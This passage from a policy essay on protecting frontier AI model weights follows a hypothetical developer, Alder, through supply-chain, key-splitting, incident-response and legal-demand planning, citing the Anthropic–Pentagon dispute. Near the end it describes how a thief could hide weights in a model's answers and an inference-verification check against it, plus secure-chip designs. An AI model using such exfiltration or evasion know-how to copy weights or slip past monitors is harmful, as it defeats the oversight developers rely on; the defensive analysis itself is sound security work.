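When Alder then buys its equipment, the NIST controls in the draft call for reviews of suppliers' "foreign ownership, control or influence". An American cloud company passes easily, while the Norwegian landlord gets a long questionnaire. But the American company is the supplier an American agency could most easily order to help in secret.

Thiergart and colleagues already want companies to keep an inventory of suppliers, with the products they provide and how critical each one is. Alder could add a column for the governments that can compel each supplier. It could also ask suppliers to promise to tell it about legal demands that affect it, where the law allows. The draft has main contractors pass security terms on to their subcontractors, and they could pass on this promise in the same way. Filling in the column would take a few days, but the promise may be harder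 to get because a large cloud provider has little reason to change its standard contract for one customer.

For the links between its sites, Alder could buy its two encryption devices from companies in different countries, so that no single government could pressure both makers. This would cost more, because the foreign device would still have to pass the American validation that the draft requires, and few may qualify.

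### Holding the emergency keys

RAND's list of attack methods includes "additional (less secure) copies" of sensitive data and less secure ways of logging in. A legal department can create both with good intentions. If a rival sues Alder, its lawyers may put a copy of the model in their evidence archive. A compliance officer may hold a master key in case the usual custodians are ill. This emergency access, which RAND had warned about, would bypass the draft's two-person rule, so an official would need to persuade, frighten or deceive only one lawyer.

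The cheapest remedy is to keep the weights out of the archive and split the master key among several people. The draft allows for this under the name of split knowledge, and a standard method needs only school algebra. Treat the key as a number *s*, choose random numbers *a* and *b*, and draw the curve *f(x) = s + ax + bx²*. Give each of five people one point on the curve, at a different *x* other than zero. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this shape, so any three people can work out *f*(0), which is *s*. Two points fit a curve for every possible value of *s*, so two people learn nothing. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime.)

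Alder could give two shares to people in San Francisco, two to people in London and one to someone in Norway. No single country would then have the three shares needed to recover the key, and if Alder lost either of the larger offices, the other three people could still recover it. Similarly, Alder could require staff in two countries to approve routine exports of the weights.

Alder must still produce the weights if an American court validly orders it to, and its rules should tell the people in London what to do if that happens. The benefit of this arrangement is that nobody can release the weights alone, so senior managers and lawyers hear about a request before the weights are moved. The software is cheap. The bigger drawbacks are delay, especially across time zones, and the need for thoroughly vetted custodians in three countries. British or Norwegian law might also impose conflicting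 duties on a local custodian, so Alder should take legal advice on that before a crisis.

### Responding to a break-in

Alder finds that someone in London has used a stolen login to explore its network. Its plan follows the NSA-led guidance, so it calls CISA or the FBI. This is usually the right decision, because the intruder is probably foreign and the FBI may be able to help. *AI Security Priorities*, which drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, ranks improved incident sharing among AI companies, the wider industry and government as the field's second most important need.

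But if the intruder works for an American agency, or for an ally that shares information with one, the report may reach the intruder, who would learn what Alder had noticed and could erase the rest of the evidence.

Alder can reduce this risk without withholding the report. Before sending it, staff copy the logs and affected disks to storage that the network can't reach, and an outside security firm and a lawyer each keep a set. The plan also names another lawful place to complain, such as an inspector general or a court, in case the evidence points to Alder's own government. This would take a few hours and a retainer for the security firm. California's reporting deadlines leave enough time for this, except perhaps when someone is in imminent danger.

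The plan should also warn staff not to decide too quickly who broke in. Since the Vault 7 leak of CIA hacking tools, finding an American tool in an attack is weak evidence that the US government was behind it. A company that wrongly suspected the FBI and put off calling it could give a foreign intelligence service the extra day it needed to finish the operation.

### Answering a government demand

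A few months later, a man phones Alder's London office and says he works for an American agency and needs a copy of the model that evening because lives are at risk. Alder's plan covers spies, burglars and hackers, but it has no procedure for a legal demand. The person who answers might give the weights to an impostor or turn away a genuine official. They might also respond to a valid order for a week of access logs by handing over the whole model to be safe.

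Urgency makes these mistakes more likely. NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of using the two-person rule when public safety requires an immediate response. That is sensible advice for a chemical plant, but an impostor would also claim an emergency to get around the rule.

Alder needs about two pages of written rules:

- One legal team receives every demand, and nobody else may accept one.
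- A lawyer confirms the demand with the court or agency, using contact details that did not come from the caller.
- The lawyer writes down which law the demand relies on and exactly what it covers. If either is unclear, the lawyer asks the agency or goes to court.
- Alder provides what a valid order requires, and records what left and who received it.

Alder also needs a lawyer in each country, and access to an American lawyer with a security clearance, because showing a classified order to anyone else may be illegal. Writing the rules might take a few weeks. Keeping lawyers on call costs more, but a company of Alder's size probably pays for some of this already.

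### Anthropic and the US defence department

A lawyer can usually spot a caller posing as an official, but may find it much harder to judge whether a real official is asking for more than the law allows. Anthropic faced this problem in 2026. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

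On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created with sabotage by adversaries in mind, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with the company.

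The courts have disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair process and gone beyond the statute. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

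The dispute was about how the government could use the models. Nobody accused the department of trying to steal weights, so we can learn little about covert theft from the case. But it shows how fast a home government can apply pressure. Anthropic had three days to answer the ultimatum, and the orders against it first appeared on social media, five days before the company received a formal letter. If Alder faced the same deadline without written rules, it might spend the first day working out who was allowed to reply.

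The case also shows how pressure can reach a developer through its suppliers. Lin found nothing in the statute that let Hegseth bar contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But a cloud company with large military contracts might obey such an order long before a court ruled on it. Alder could use its supplier list to identify which suppliers depend on government work and arrange substitutes for the most important of them.

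### After a government has a copy

If Alder sells its model to the defence department, or hands over a copy under a valid order, its published plan doesn't cover what happens next. RAND considers it important to plan how to limit the harm after a theft, but its 2024 study leaves this out and doesn't deal with copies that a company supplies willingly.

Anthropic's position shows how little control a developer keeps. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits on military use existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see what the department typed into the model. After delivery, it couldn't change the model or shut it down. The military version recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

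Alder might therefore never learn that a contractor had copied the model, that the department had shared it with an ally, or that a foreign service had stolen it from either. A theft from a government network could do as much damage as a theft from Alder, and Alder's defences could not prevent it.

The easiest remedy is for Alder and the recipient to agree on terms before delivery. The terms would cover where the copy may run, who else may receive it, how well the recipient must protect it, how soon the recipient must tell Alder about a loss, and when the recipient must delete the copy. If a court orders the transfer, Alder's lawyers can ask the judge to set similar conditions. Alder should also decide in advance whom to warn if the copy leaks. Planning this might take a one-day exercise each year.

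These terms are easy to draft, but insisting on them could be expensive. Anthropic says its designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Alder would have a better chance with terms about safekeeping than Anthropic had with limits on use, because the department doesn't want a contractor to lose the model either. But the protection would only be contractual, and Alder would have few ways to check whether the department was keeping to the terms.

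### Describing the security to others

The last gap appears when Alder announces that it has reached SL5 without mentioning RAND's assumption that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A customer in Germany might rely on that claim when deciding whether to trust Alder with its data, and Alder's board might rely on it when deciding whether to train a more dangerous model. A claim that is too broad also carries some legal risk under California's law.

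Security engineers often state their assumptions when the subject is technical. The SL5 draft, for example, warns that companies will need something other than its limit on outgoing data if a model isn't much larger than its answers. Alder could treat the attacker in the same way:

> We designed our defences to stop covert theft by foreign states. We have not shown that these defences would stop a government with legal power over our staff, suppliers or buildings.

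The second sentence is easy to write, but it may lead to awkward questions from customers, and a competitor may go on claiming SL5 without it. Alder should probably add it first, because this needs nobody else's agreement and makes the claim accurate straight away.

### Hardware that keeps weights from being copied

The measures described so far rely on people following rules. Chips that never expose the weights would offer stronger protection, particularly in Norway, where the police answer to another government and could remove the machines.

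In the design that Thiergart and colleagues describe, the weights reach the chip encrypted. The chip blocks the surrounding computer's access to its memory, decrypts the weights internally and does the calculation. It then encrypts anything sensitive before restoring the computer's access. Each chip also holds a secret identity key from the factory, which it uses to prove that it is genuine and running approved software. Alder could keep the decryption keys in San Francisco and release them only to chips that provided this proof. If a chip detected tampering, it might erase its contents. Anyone who seized the machines would get encrypted files and have to ask Alder openly for the keys.

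Chips on sale don't yet do all of this. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the computer's main processor to keep their memory private. Commercial designs leave physical attacks out of their threat models, but a government that controls the building can take a chip away and attack it in a laboratory. An attacker may also be able to leak data by combining several approved operations. *AI Security Priorities* ranks hardware protection of running models fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth.

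A thief may also try to smuggle the weights out in the model's ordinary answers, by choosing words that encode them. This matters most in a data centre that serves the public, because it sends out too much data for a very tight limit on outgoing data to be practical. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a check for this. A language model picks each word partly at random, using a starting number called a seed to generate the random choices. A separate, trusted server with the same model and seed can work out which words the model should have picked, apart from small differences between machines. If the words don't match, someone may have altered the answer.

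Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, it cut the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to below 0.5 per cent, which makes a theft at least 200 times slower (1 ÷ 0.005). If a service sent out as much data each day as the model contains, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then, Alder might have replaced the model. The method works only if the thief doesn't also control the checking server, which is one of the trust assumptions the researchers set out.

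Hardware security features are by far the most expensive remedy. Chip makers have to build them in before they finalise a design, so Alder would need to request them years in advance, probably together with other customers. They also wouldn't protect against an order served on Alder itself, because Alder has the keys. For one data centre abroad, keeping the best model at home is much cheaper.

### The national security objection

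An official might object that this planning gets in the way of legitimate work. Alder is an American company whose models may matter in a war, and under its plan a lawyer in San Francisco or an engineer in London could delay something the armed forces urgently need.

The appeals court took a similar worry seriously. In April it declined to suspend Anthropic's designation while the case continued, weighing a limited financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's access to AI during an active conflict. Its September opinion refers to the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty of letting a vital supplier keep control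 over lawful military uses.

Most of Alder's remedies don't give it that kind of control. A jurisdiction table, a better rule on reporting approaches and an honest public claim don't affect what a soldier can do with the model. Checking a demand also protects the government, since the caller may be a foreign spy posing as an American official, or an American official acting without authority. Even Thayer agrees with Lin that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

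The objection is stronger against the remedies that add delay or involve more people. If the FBI is secretly investigating one of Alder's engineers, a rule that brings in colleagues from London could expose the investigation. Alder should let a small group of cleared lawyers handle secret orders, and require approvals from several countries only when someone wants to move the weights. It should also set a time limit for checking urgent demands, perhaps a few hours, and keep someone available at night to meet it.

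The government may also treat the planning itself as hostile. The defence department's written case against Anthropic cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic now argues that the appeals ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Alder's plan doesn't involve refusing a valid order, and Alder would be wise to tell the agencies it works with about the rules before it needs them. An official who already knows which number to call and how long the check takes has less reason to see the check as obstruction.

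Hardware needs the most care. A chip that erases itself when someone tampers with it makes sense in Alder's Norwegian data centre, where a mistake loses a day's work and there is another copy in San Francisco. In a military system, it could cause the sudden failure that worried the appeals court. Alder should leave this feature out of any model it supplies for combat unless the department asks for it, and the contract should state that Alder cannot switch the model off.
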